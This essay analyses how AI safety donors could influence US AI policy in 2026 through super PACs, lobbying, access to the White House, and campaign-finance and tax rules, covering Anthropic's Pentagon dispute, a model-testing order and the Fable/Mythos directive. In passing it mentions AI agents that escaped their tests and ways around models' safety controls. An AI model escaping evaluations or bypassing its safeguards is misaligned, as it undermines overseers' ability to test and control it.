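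Spending on AI politics could soon grow a great deal if donors became slightly more willing to fund it. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If donors put the equivalent of 1% of that into AI politics, the $370 million would be more than four times what AI super PACs spent on federal races in 2026. But global health and animal welfare charities are already competing for the money, and Pollard quotes a historian of philanthropy who thinks few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

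In 2026, the industry's main super PAC network stalled while safety groups kept raising money, so the two sides' election budgets didn't grow together. The next few years could look more like the tripled budgets in the table, because the industry has reason to fear the new Congress and Anthropic's staff will be able to sell their shares once the lock-ups end. A safety donor who spends before then faces less competition from other safety donors than one who waits.

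### If AI shares fall

Share prices can also drop, and pledges made in shares drop with them, which makes it hard for donors to plan a budget. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. On the second of those days it fell 1.4% while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose about 6%. By December 4, Fortune reported, it was about 45% above the listing price, which would make the founders' pledge worth roughly $160 billion.

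If AI shares fell, each extra dollar would have more effect for anyone who still had money to spend. If a window is open and both budgets in the extension halve, to $15 million and $50 million, the safeguard's chance drops from 17% to 13%, but another $1 million adds 0.76 percentage points instead of 0.46.

The case for holding AI shares as a hedge is weaker when both sides' budgets grow with AI. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to triple or to halve, both sides' budgets rise or fall with them, and the window is open either way. The table shows how many points a small donor gains for each $1 million originally saved.

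| Held as | Shares triple | Shares halve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Cash | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The shares return 75% on average and the cash returns nothing, yet the two donors have almost the same influence, because other donors own the same shares and have more to spend when they rise. If a safeguard matters twice as much when AI shares triple, because that is when progress is fastest, the donor with shares comes out ahead, at 0.73 against 0.56. The hedge therefore works only if the stakes rise enough to offset other donors' larger budgets.

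A bad accident could also open a policy window and push down AI share prices in the same week, because investors would expect stricter rules or lost customers. A donor who had planned to sell shares to pay for a campaign would then have to sell after prices had fallen. Keeping the first few months' budget in cash would avoid this, but the donor would miss some of the gains if AI shares kept rising.

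## What can money influence when the White House decides?

Lobbying for a bill or electing its sponsors helps only if Congress makes the decision. In 2026, President Trump and his agencies made the federal decisions that most restricted AI companies. They made some within days, and only a few outsiders had any say.

### Why fast progress favours the executive

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, as DW reported. Three days later the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw them. Congress had months to respond to the break-in at Hugging Face but hadn't passed a law by December. When new models arrive every few weeks, only an official who can act within days can respond to a particular model.

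Presidents and their officials can also act on AI without waiting for a vote in Congress, by using powers it granted for other purposes. Procurement law lets agencies refuse to buy from a supplier they consider a security risk. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department stop companies from giving sensitive technology to foreigners. Much of the evidence about dangerous models is also secret, which limits how many people are involved.

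The administration couldn't lawfully require a licence for every new model unless an existing or new statute authorised it, as an article in Just Security explains. Fast progress is also only one reason power moved to the White House. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, before the incidents of 2026, because Congress had refused to preempt those laws. A president who likes to act alone would probably have made some of these decisions even if AI had progressed slowly.

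### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first big decision of 2026 grew out of a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared the Pentagon might use it for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and refused to back down. On February 27 Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

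The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a judge in California ruled that the designation under one statute was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

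Outside groups had no obvious way to influence this decision. The failed negotiations before it were between the company and defence officials, and Congress had no vote on the result. The courts offered another chance to change it, but judges often hesitate to overrule the government on security. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeals judges at a hearing in May asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all.

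### An order postponed, then signed

In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the administration drafted an executive order in response. The order would have invited companies to give security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials negotiated the text for weeks and briefed the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order.

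Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he called off the ceremony while some of the invited executives were still on their way to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned him to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Semafor reported that they succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

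The victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The new order set a review period of up to 30 days instead of 90. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives security officials most of the control. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework.

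The AI model evaluation framework was finished in early August. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller AI companies objected to the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Safety donors had the same problem, because it is hard to lobby for improvements to a rule without having read it.

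### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. The department told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

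Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the letter. The government never published it or named the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence. Officials had regularly sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one this broad. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models.

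The department withdrew the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, 2026), and the models returned the next day. It isn't public who persuaded officials to issue the directive or to withdraw it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had accepted limits without any known legal order. On June 26 it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said it didn't want the arrangement to become the norm.

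Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that this happened, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. If so, the industry's lobbying shortened the formal review period, but within a month the government was controlling releases more tightly than the draft order had proposed.

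### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began as a conversation at a state dinner for China's president in late September, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent round a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. Huang gathered support among the other guests, and he and some officials reportedly helped shape the text.

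Trump and six executives signed it after a White House lunch on September 29. The six were Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended, but their companies didn't sign.

The accord is not based on any statute. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to steps including internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord fits on one page and sets no deadlines or penalties.

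On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A president can set up such a group on his own authority. Putting an intelligence official in charge moves AI policy further from the congressional committees that donors know how to lobby.

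### What the executives gave

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calculated that the executives at the September lunch, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's causes (Dayen 2026, *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*). The total covers Trump's campaign, his super PAC (MAGA Inc.), his inauguration, settlements of his lawsuits, and projects such as the new White House ballroom.

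Musk accounts for $105 million of this, or 46%. He also runs a rocket company and a car company with plenty of other business before the government, so his money should not all be counted as spending on AI policy. Zuckerberg and Pichai each account for $23 million. Most of Pichai's share is probably the $22 million that Google paid toward the ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube.

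The tally was also incomplete, crediting Huang with only $1 million. Two weeks later, the Washington Post published a list of the ballroom's donors showing that Nvidia had committed $25 million and asked to remain anonymous. According to Tech Oversight Project's summary of the list, *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), technology companies and their executives had committed more than $126 million of the $333 million raised, and at least $77 million of the total came from donors who wanted anonymity.

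Other gifts came earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to the inauguration, and another company he co-founded gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Brockman and his wife later gave the super PAC $25 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026).

### What would show influence?

The $227 million is at most evidence of access. The guests ran some of the world's largest technology companies, and a president holding a lunch about AI would have invited many of them even if they had given him nothing. Musk and Huang both sat next to Trump, although by the figures known that day, one had given about a hundred times as much as the other.

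CREW's *Fifteen companies have contributed to at least three of Trump’s pet projects* (2026) has the same weakness. CREW, a nonprofit that investigates government ethics, found that 13 of the 15 top corporate contributors had met Trump or joined him at events or on trips. To know what the gifts bought, we would need the figure for similar companies that gave nothing. If 12 of 15 such companies had similar contact with him, the gifts would have bought hardly any access.

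Influence is even harder to establish, because donors tend to want things Trump already favours. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's early gifts produced clear "returns" in policy, but Trump promised lighter regulation to everyone. The best tests are decisions where donors disagreed with each other or wanted something Trump was about to refuse. The table compares some of the largest known gifts with what happened.

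| Donor | Known gifts to Trump's causes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | $105 million | Trump postponed the May order after his call, then signed a weaker one |
| Zuckerberg and Meta | $23 million | The same, and Zuckerberg later drafted the accord |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Trump postponed the May order, which OpenAI supported, and OpenAI later limited GPT-5.6 under pressure |
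| Nvidia and Huang | $26 million | Nvidia made its deal to sell advanced chips to China nearly three months before its ballroom gift |

The postponed order is the strongest case for money's influence on White House decisions. Trump had been ready to sign, but three wealthy men objected and he changed his mind within hours. However, Sacks may have been the most important of the three, and his access came from having worked in the White House. He attended official briefings on the order even after leaving that job. OpenAI's side also had a $25 million donor, and it lost. Trump said he didn't want to risk America's lead over China, so the callers may just have reminded him of something he already believed.

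Nvidia's ballroom gift can't have caused a deal made months earlier, unless the company had promised the money in advance. The gift could have been a thank-you or an attempt to secure the next deal. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang, the head of Nvidia, met Trump in December 2025 and discussed export controls on the company's chips. But he could probably have gotten that meeting without the gift.

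In May the government was blocking Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It didn't apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Kahn reports this difference without explaining it. One possible reason is that OpenAI's leaders had given millions to Trump's causes. Others are that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and had the stronger model.

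Call records and early drafts would be better evidence. Starting in January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand them, though the White House may refuse.

### What researchers know about access

For a donor waiting for a crisis, the most relevant study of access to the executive branch is *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* by Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016). In November 2008, during the financial crisis, news broke that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues identified financial companies whose executives had met Geithner when he ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or had served with him on nonprofit boards.

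Shares in the connected companies rose by about 6% more than expected on the first full day of trading and by about 12% over ten days. They fell when a problem with Geithner's taxes threatened his confirmation. For a company worth $10 billion, 12% is $1.2 billion.

Investors evidently thought that knowing the Treasury secretary was worth a great deal when he could decide which banks to save. The study measures their expectations, not what Geithner did, so they may have been wrong. None of the connections was a campaign contribution. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, officials have unusual freedom to act and turn to the small circle of people they already know. This helps the case for spending on relationships before a crisis, but not for spending large sums once it starts.

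Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the President's Friends*, studied access under more ordinary conditions, using the visitor logs that Obama's White House published between 2009 and 2015 to find more than 2,000 meetings between corporate executives and officials. A company's shares gained about 0.9% more than expected over roughly ten weeks around a meeting. Companies also tended to win more government contracts afterwards and get some relief from regulation.

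Executives might seek meetings just when their companies have good news coming, which would produce the same pattern. Brown and Huang therefore also looked at the 2016 election, when Trump's surprise victory made access to Obama's officials almost worthless. Shares in companies that had such access did worse over the following days than shares in similar companies that hadn't. Companies close to Obama may have differed in other ways that investors expected Trump to punish, but the result suggests that access is valuable and is lost when the president leaves office. A donor who now builds a relationship with Trump's advisers can't count on it after January 2029.

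Less wealthy groups seem to get less from access. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied the president's budget office, which reviews major regulations before agencies issue them. They compared the text of regulations before and after review, and matched the changes to records of lobbying meetings. Regulations changed more when interest groups had lobbied the office. The association held when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

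Businesses may ask for easier changes, such as deleting a requirement, and they may lobby mainly on rules that officials already plan to soften. Still, the finding gives safety donors reason to doubt that a meeting would be worth as much to them as it is to Meta. They also may not get a meeting. The budget office's reviews of regulations leave a public record and generally let any group ask to be heard, but the directive to Anthropic, the testing framework and the accord weren't regulations and went through no such review.

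### One decision instead of five

Campaign money generally matters less in the White House than in Congress. Trump can't run for president again, so a super PAC can't threaten his re-election, and adverts in House districts affect him only indirectly. Donating to projects he cares about or hiring people who have access to him might matter more.

One reason influence over a president could be worth more than influence over Congress is that a president can decide alone. In the invented example of a bill that must clear five hurdles, a donation that added 5 percentage points to the chance of clearing one hurdle raised the bill's chance of passing by only 1.2 points in a quiet year. If a single person decides, raising the chance that he agrees by 5 points raises the chance of success by the full 5 points.

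Executive decisions don't last as long as laws, though. President Biden's order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded it, and the directive on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. Suppose a law would stay in force for ten years and an order for 15 months. Multiplying the gain in probability by the years in force gives 12 for the law (1.2 × 10) and 6.25 for the order (5 × 1.25), so on these assumptions the donation would be better spent on Congress.

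But if AI progress is so fast that only the next 15 months matter, the law's score drops to 1.5 while the order's stays at 6.25. The White House would then be about four times as good a target.

That result depends on the generous assumption that the donor can move the president as easily as one committee in Congress. Musk may be able to do that. A safety donor with $10 million could match what Microsoft committed to the ballroom but might gain little influence, since Microsoft is worth trillions and gets invited to the White House anyway.

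### What else reaches these officials

Officials who have to decide quickly need somebody to tell them what a model can do. This gives technical experts a chance to influence the decision without making a gift to the president.

The government is short of such experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models that companies share voluntarily. Its staff don't necessarily have access to classified information or to the intelligence agencies' cyber expertise. In May, Commerce and the intelligence agencies were competing for control of testing. The June order gave the main decision to the NSA, which suggests that an agency with secret information and skilled staff can win an argument inside the government.

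Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the resources for testing unclear. Donors could therefore influence executive decisions by pushing Congress, where safety groups already have allies, to fund testing.

Donors can also pay specialists to advise from outside government or prepare for jobs in it. At $250,000 a year each, $10 million would support ten specialists for four years. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that technology companies have already done something similar by hiring people with close ties to the administration. The lobbying firm BGR included commentary from a former counsel to Vice President Vance when it explained the June order to its clients.

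Safety groups have experts, but much of their work is public. After the summer's incidents, the legal research group LawAI joined the think tank CSIS to discuss how AI agents had escaped their tests, and LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate. An official could learn from such an event, but it can't replace a classified briefing by someone the official trusts, and the briefer needs a security clearance. Clearances often take months, so donors have to start well before they need cleared experts.

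I know of no study that measures whether placing technical staff changes security officials' decisions. The Geithner study makes such an effect plausible, but a specialist who joins an agency works for that agency and may come to disagree with the donor who paid for the training.

### Were safety donors shut out?

The week Trump postponed the order looks bad for the safety side, because three private phone calls apparently influenced him more than an open letter from his own supporters. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed the letter, which urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after he postponed the order, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported government testing.

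Similarly, executives wrote the September accord with help from officials. It gave the government and the public no role, which Dayen objects to. Public First Action had focused on elections and public campaigns, which did not get it invited to a state dinner.

Anthropic, which had given Public First Action more than any other known donor, is the exception because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had access to Trump. The two had a private dinner shortly before the lunch, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), even though Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Amodei then signed the accord, while warning that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". His access didn't get him binding rules, and it probably came from running a leading AI company, a position no other safety donor can buy.

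Safety donors may not have been needed to get the administration to act. Trump entered office promising to leave AI companies alone, but his officials drafted a testing order after seeing what Mythos could do. They blocked Fable after reports of ways around its safety controls. The accord and task force came after a summer of incidents and rising public anger. No public evidence ties any of these steps to safety donors' money. If events would have forced the administration to act anyway, an extra dollar spent urging it to act achieved nothing.

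However, the incidents didn't determine what the administration would do. The review period could have been 90 days or 30. The directive on Fable could have covered a few dangerous uses instead of all foreigners, and the accord could have had deadlines. Zuckerberg was the accord's policy entrepreneur, in Kingdon's terms, because he had a page of text ready when the president wanted something to sign.

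A safety donor could have paid for a rival text and for someone whom White House staff would listen to. Trump dislikes regulation, so he probably would not have chosen a strict version, but a deadline for the first audits would have been a modest request. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The safety donors' allies in the new Congress can turn the accord into a bill, and six of the industry's leaders will then have to explain why they oppose a binding version of what they have already signed.

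## How quickly can safety donors legally spend?

The case for waiting assumes that safety donors can spend in time. Under American law, that depends largely on where they keep their money beforehand. A donor can give $10 million in cash to a super PAC in a day, but once that money is in a charitable foundation, none of it can go to a super PAC, even in a crisis.

### Six places for the money

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the tax rules for nonprofits. The table combines the gift limits in the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) with tax rules explained in Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

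| Recipient | Election spending | Lobbying on bills | Limit on each gift | Public donor names | Tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign (hard money) | Yes | Not its purpose | $3,500 per election | Yes, above $200 | No |
| Super PAC | Unlimited, but not coordinated with candidates | Not its purpose | None | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) | Yes, if it isn't the main activity | Unlimited | None | Usually not | No |
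| 501(c)(3) public charity | None | Limited | None | Usually not | Yes |
| Private foundation | None | Almost none | None | Yes | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund | None | Mostly through the charities it supports | None | Usually not | Yes |

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when the money goes in and later recommends which charities should get it.

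### Why candidates prefer small gifts

In the 2025–26 cycle, one person could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, or $7,000 in total, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). That cycle ended on November 3, 2026. The FEC adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so the next adjustment is due in 2027. One person may give to any number of candidates, but giving $7,000 to each of 50 candidates would use only $350,000 of a $10 million fund. It is a crime to get around the limit by paying other people to give in their own names.

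Employees of AI companies have given a lot this way. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. They gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work in areas related to AI safety. Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Alex Bores and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's main AI safety law.

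A campaign can spend direct donations, known as hard money, on whatever it needs most, such as staff, rallies or adverts. A super PAC can't plan its spending with the candidate, so it has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want to be fully funded with hard money before outside groups step in, partly because an outside group's mistake can hurt the candidate it supports.

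Candidates also pay less for broadcast advertising. Federal law makes broadcasters charge them the lowest rate for comparable airtime in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs aren't entitled to this rate, and the rule doesn't cover online adverts. If a television slot cost a candidate $1,000 and a super PAC $2,500 (invented prices), the $186,000 that Bores received from Anthropic employees would buy as much airtime as $465,000 from a super PAC.

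These advantages don't make up for the difference in scale. AI super PACs had spent about $25 million by the time Transformer published its analysis, roughly 28 times what Anthropic's staff had given, and there is no sign in the data that a dollar of hard money does 28 times as much good as a dollar of super PAC money. Hard money is probably the best use of the first few thousand dollars a donor spends on a race, but raising $1 million for one candidate's primary takes at least 286 people giving the maximum. A donor who wants hard money available in a crisis needs to know those people beforehand.

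### Parties after NRSC v. FEC

On June 30, 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* (NRSC v. FEC), the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Parties can now pay for unlimited advertising that they plan with a candidate (Covington, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026).

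Under the 2025–26 limits, one person could give $44,300 a year to each of a party's three national committees, or $132,900 in all, not counting special accounts for things like buildings and legal costs. This is far more than that person could give to a candidate. But the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) notes that earmarking rules still apply. A gift that a donor directs through the party to a particular candidate counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate.

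A safety donor can't use the party to get around the cap for someone like Bores, because party leaders decide where the money goes and usually care more about winning a majority than about AI. The ruling also left the limits on gifts to parties unchanged and doesn't let super PACs coordinate with candidates, according to Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

In *NRSC v. FEC*, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) expect parties to attract more money but super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups to stay popular. They also expect more joint fundraising committees, which let candidates and parties raise money together. A donor can write one large cheque to such a committee, which divides it among its members within the usual limits. This would save time in a crisis, but the donor would have to accept the committee's choice of candidates.

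### Super PACs and 501(c)(4)s

Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups can both take a $10 million gift at once. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* traces much of the growth in nonprofit election spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which allowed corporations, including nonprofits, to spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates. Tax law still bars a 501(c)(4) from making campaigning its primary activity. The law sets no exact threshold, but lawyers often advise groups to keep campaigning below half of their spending.

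A new 501(c)(4) can start work without waiting for IRS approval, though it must notify the agency within 60 days of forming. Late in the 2026 midterms, a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier put at least $26 million into Democratic super PACs, according to Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. A watchdog group then filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit. The case shows that a new group can spend millions within weeks, but it doesn't show whether the money was well spent.

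Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, and the law treats the cost of an advert planned with a candidate as a contribution. Outsiders often can't tell whether a super PAC and a candidate have planned an advert together. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that a government accountability group raised concerns about close ties between Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, a super PAC. Close ties don't prove that the two planned any spending together.

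Several AI executives have funded MAGA Inc., a super PAC that had more than $400 million. Speaking to reporters about its funds, President Trump said, "This is my money that I control." Federal officeholders are not allowed to control groups that raise unlimited money for federal elections, so Campaign Legal Center (2026) cited his words in a complaint to the FEC.

### Who may not give

Foreign nationals may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs, or otherwise spend money on American elections. The ban doesn't cover permanent residents, but it does cover the many AI company employees who are in the United States on temporary visas. These employees can still fund research, or give to a 501(c)(4) if the money isn't spent on elections.

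Federal contractors may not give to federal candidates, parties or super PACs. Transformer reports that Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI. Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that the money be kept out of elections, and such a condition would also help a contractor comply with the ban.

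A contractor's employees can still give their own money, either directly or through a company PAC. Anthropic's PAC had raised $119,019 from the company's employees when Transformer checked. Nobody may give such a PAC more than $5,000 a year, so it can't grow quickly even if the employees become very rich.

### Hidden vendors and hidden donors

Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, but its two affiliates for congressional races, Think Big and American Mission, have hidden the names of most of the businesses they pay. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had sent 94.4% to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and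 had no website.

The complaint, which covered over $10.5 million, argues that these two companies merely passed the money on to the real vendors, whom the super PACs should have named. By late October, the companies had received $38.7 million, according to figures from The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is more than the $28.4 million the network had reportedly spent on elections by mid-October, probably because the payments also covered work such as consulting and websites.

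Leading the Future has called its methods legal, and no court or regulator has ruled on them. Vendors' names can help outsiders detect coordination, because a consultant hired by both a super PAC and a candidate could pass plans from one to the other.

Public First, by contrast, keeps many of its donors secret. Transformer calculated that Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs. Including the nonprofit's later gift to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the total was probably about $15 million by the summer.

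This is legal and common in Washington. A safety donor might want anonymity to avoid retaliation from an employer or the White House. But Public First is campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent, so opponents can easily criticize its own secrecy.

### A regulator without enough members

The FEC needs at least four commissioners to approve an enforcement action or issue an advisory opinion, but it has two. It hasn't been able to hold a meeting for more than a year and a half, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Its backlog exceeds 300 cases, and nearly a third of them are approaching the five-year deadline for legal action. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the FEC couldn't enforce the law during the midterm campaign.

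On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, who would bring the FEC up to four members. The full Senate will probably confirm them before Democrats take control in January. But the FEC needs four votes to act, so its two Democrats and two Republicans would all have to agree on every case.

A group willing to break the rules therefore has an advantage over a cautious one, at least for now. Donors who want to follow the law can't get an advisory opinion on an unusual plan before they spend, so they have to rely on their own lawyers. They also can't assume that the FEC will stay weak, because a future commission could pursue a 2026 violation until 2031. If the FEC doesn't act on a complaint, the person who filed it can go to court and may eventually be able to sue the alleged violator directly.

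### Charitable money can't return to politics

Donors often put shares into a foundation or donor-advised fund in a high-income year, because they can take a tax deduction now and choose the causes later. But the gift is permanent, so a donor who might want to spend on elections can't later use that money to support or oppose candidates. Federal law "absolutely" prohibits every 501(c)(3) from doing so, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. The ban covers gifts to campaigns as well as public statements, and routing the money through a 501(c)(4) doesn't avoid it.

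A charity that breaks the ban on campaign activity can lose its tax exemption. A private foundation that spends on elections also owes a tax of 20% of the amount spent, which can rise to 100% if the foundation doesn't correct the violation. Its managers may have to pay tax too, as the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* explains.

Public charities may do some lobbying, but by default it can't be a "substantial part" of their activities, which leaves their managers unsure how much is safe. Most charities can instead file a short form to make the 501(h) election, which sets a fixed limit. A charity that does this may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. If it goes over, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying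 activity*.

A charity that spends $10 million a year and chooses the fixed limit on lobbying may spend $650,000 on it. No more than a quarter of that, $162,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Political Law Briefing (2026) notes that a charity can choose the fixed limit at any time of year, but fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so, according to research from 2012 that Chung cites. Getting charities to file the form to choose this limit is one of the cheapest ways to prepare for a crisis.

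The law lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. Twenty independent charities with budgets of $500,000 each could spend a total of $2 million on lobbying, about three times the limit for one charity with a $10 million budget. But twenty small teams would be harder to coordinate, and each would have less expertise.

Private foundations can't choose the fixed limit on lobbying spending, and they face a tax on almost any lobbying they do. They can still give general support grants to charities that lobby, as long as they don't earmark the money for lobbying.

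### Advice to agencies

For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. The IRS counts bills, ballot measures and the confirmation of officials as legislation, but not actions by executive, judicial or administrative bodies. Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy* concludes that charities may do as much advocacy as they like on agency rules and executive orders.

This exception helps safety donors, because the White House and federal agencies made many of the most important AI decisions of 2026. A foundation can pay experts to advise the Commerce Department on testing AI models, or to draft a deadline for the audits that AI companies promised in the September accord. The exception doesn't apply if the experts ask officials to support a bill. It also applies only under tax law, so a charity may still have to report contacts with senior officials under the lobbying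 disclosure law.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also exempts some work on legislation, including nonpartisan research, discussions of broad social problems, and responses to requests for technical advice. A charity's report may reach a conclusion about a bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly and doesn't urge readers to contact legislators. If a congressional committee asks in writing for technical advice, the charity's reply doesn't count toward its lobbying limit. Safety groups with allies on a committee could arrange for such a request as soon as a bill starts to advance.

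### $10 million and six weeks

Suppose the Senate will vote in six weeks on a bill that would require safety tests for advanced AI models. Three donors who support the bill have $10 million each, one in shares, one in a private foundation, and one in a donor-advised fund. The table shows what each donor could fund, and what would change if an election were six weeks away instead.

| Where the money is | Senate vote on a bill | Election |
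|---|---|---|
| Shares | Unlimited lobbying and adverts through a 501(c)(4) | Unlimited gifts to super PACs, and capped gifts to candidates and parties |
| Private foundation | Research, technical advice, and general support for charities that lobby | Nonpartisan voter education only |
| Donor-advised fund | Much the same as a foundation, if the charity running the fund agrees | Nonpartisan voter education only |

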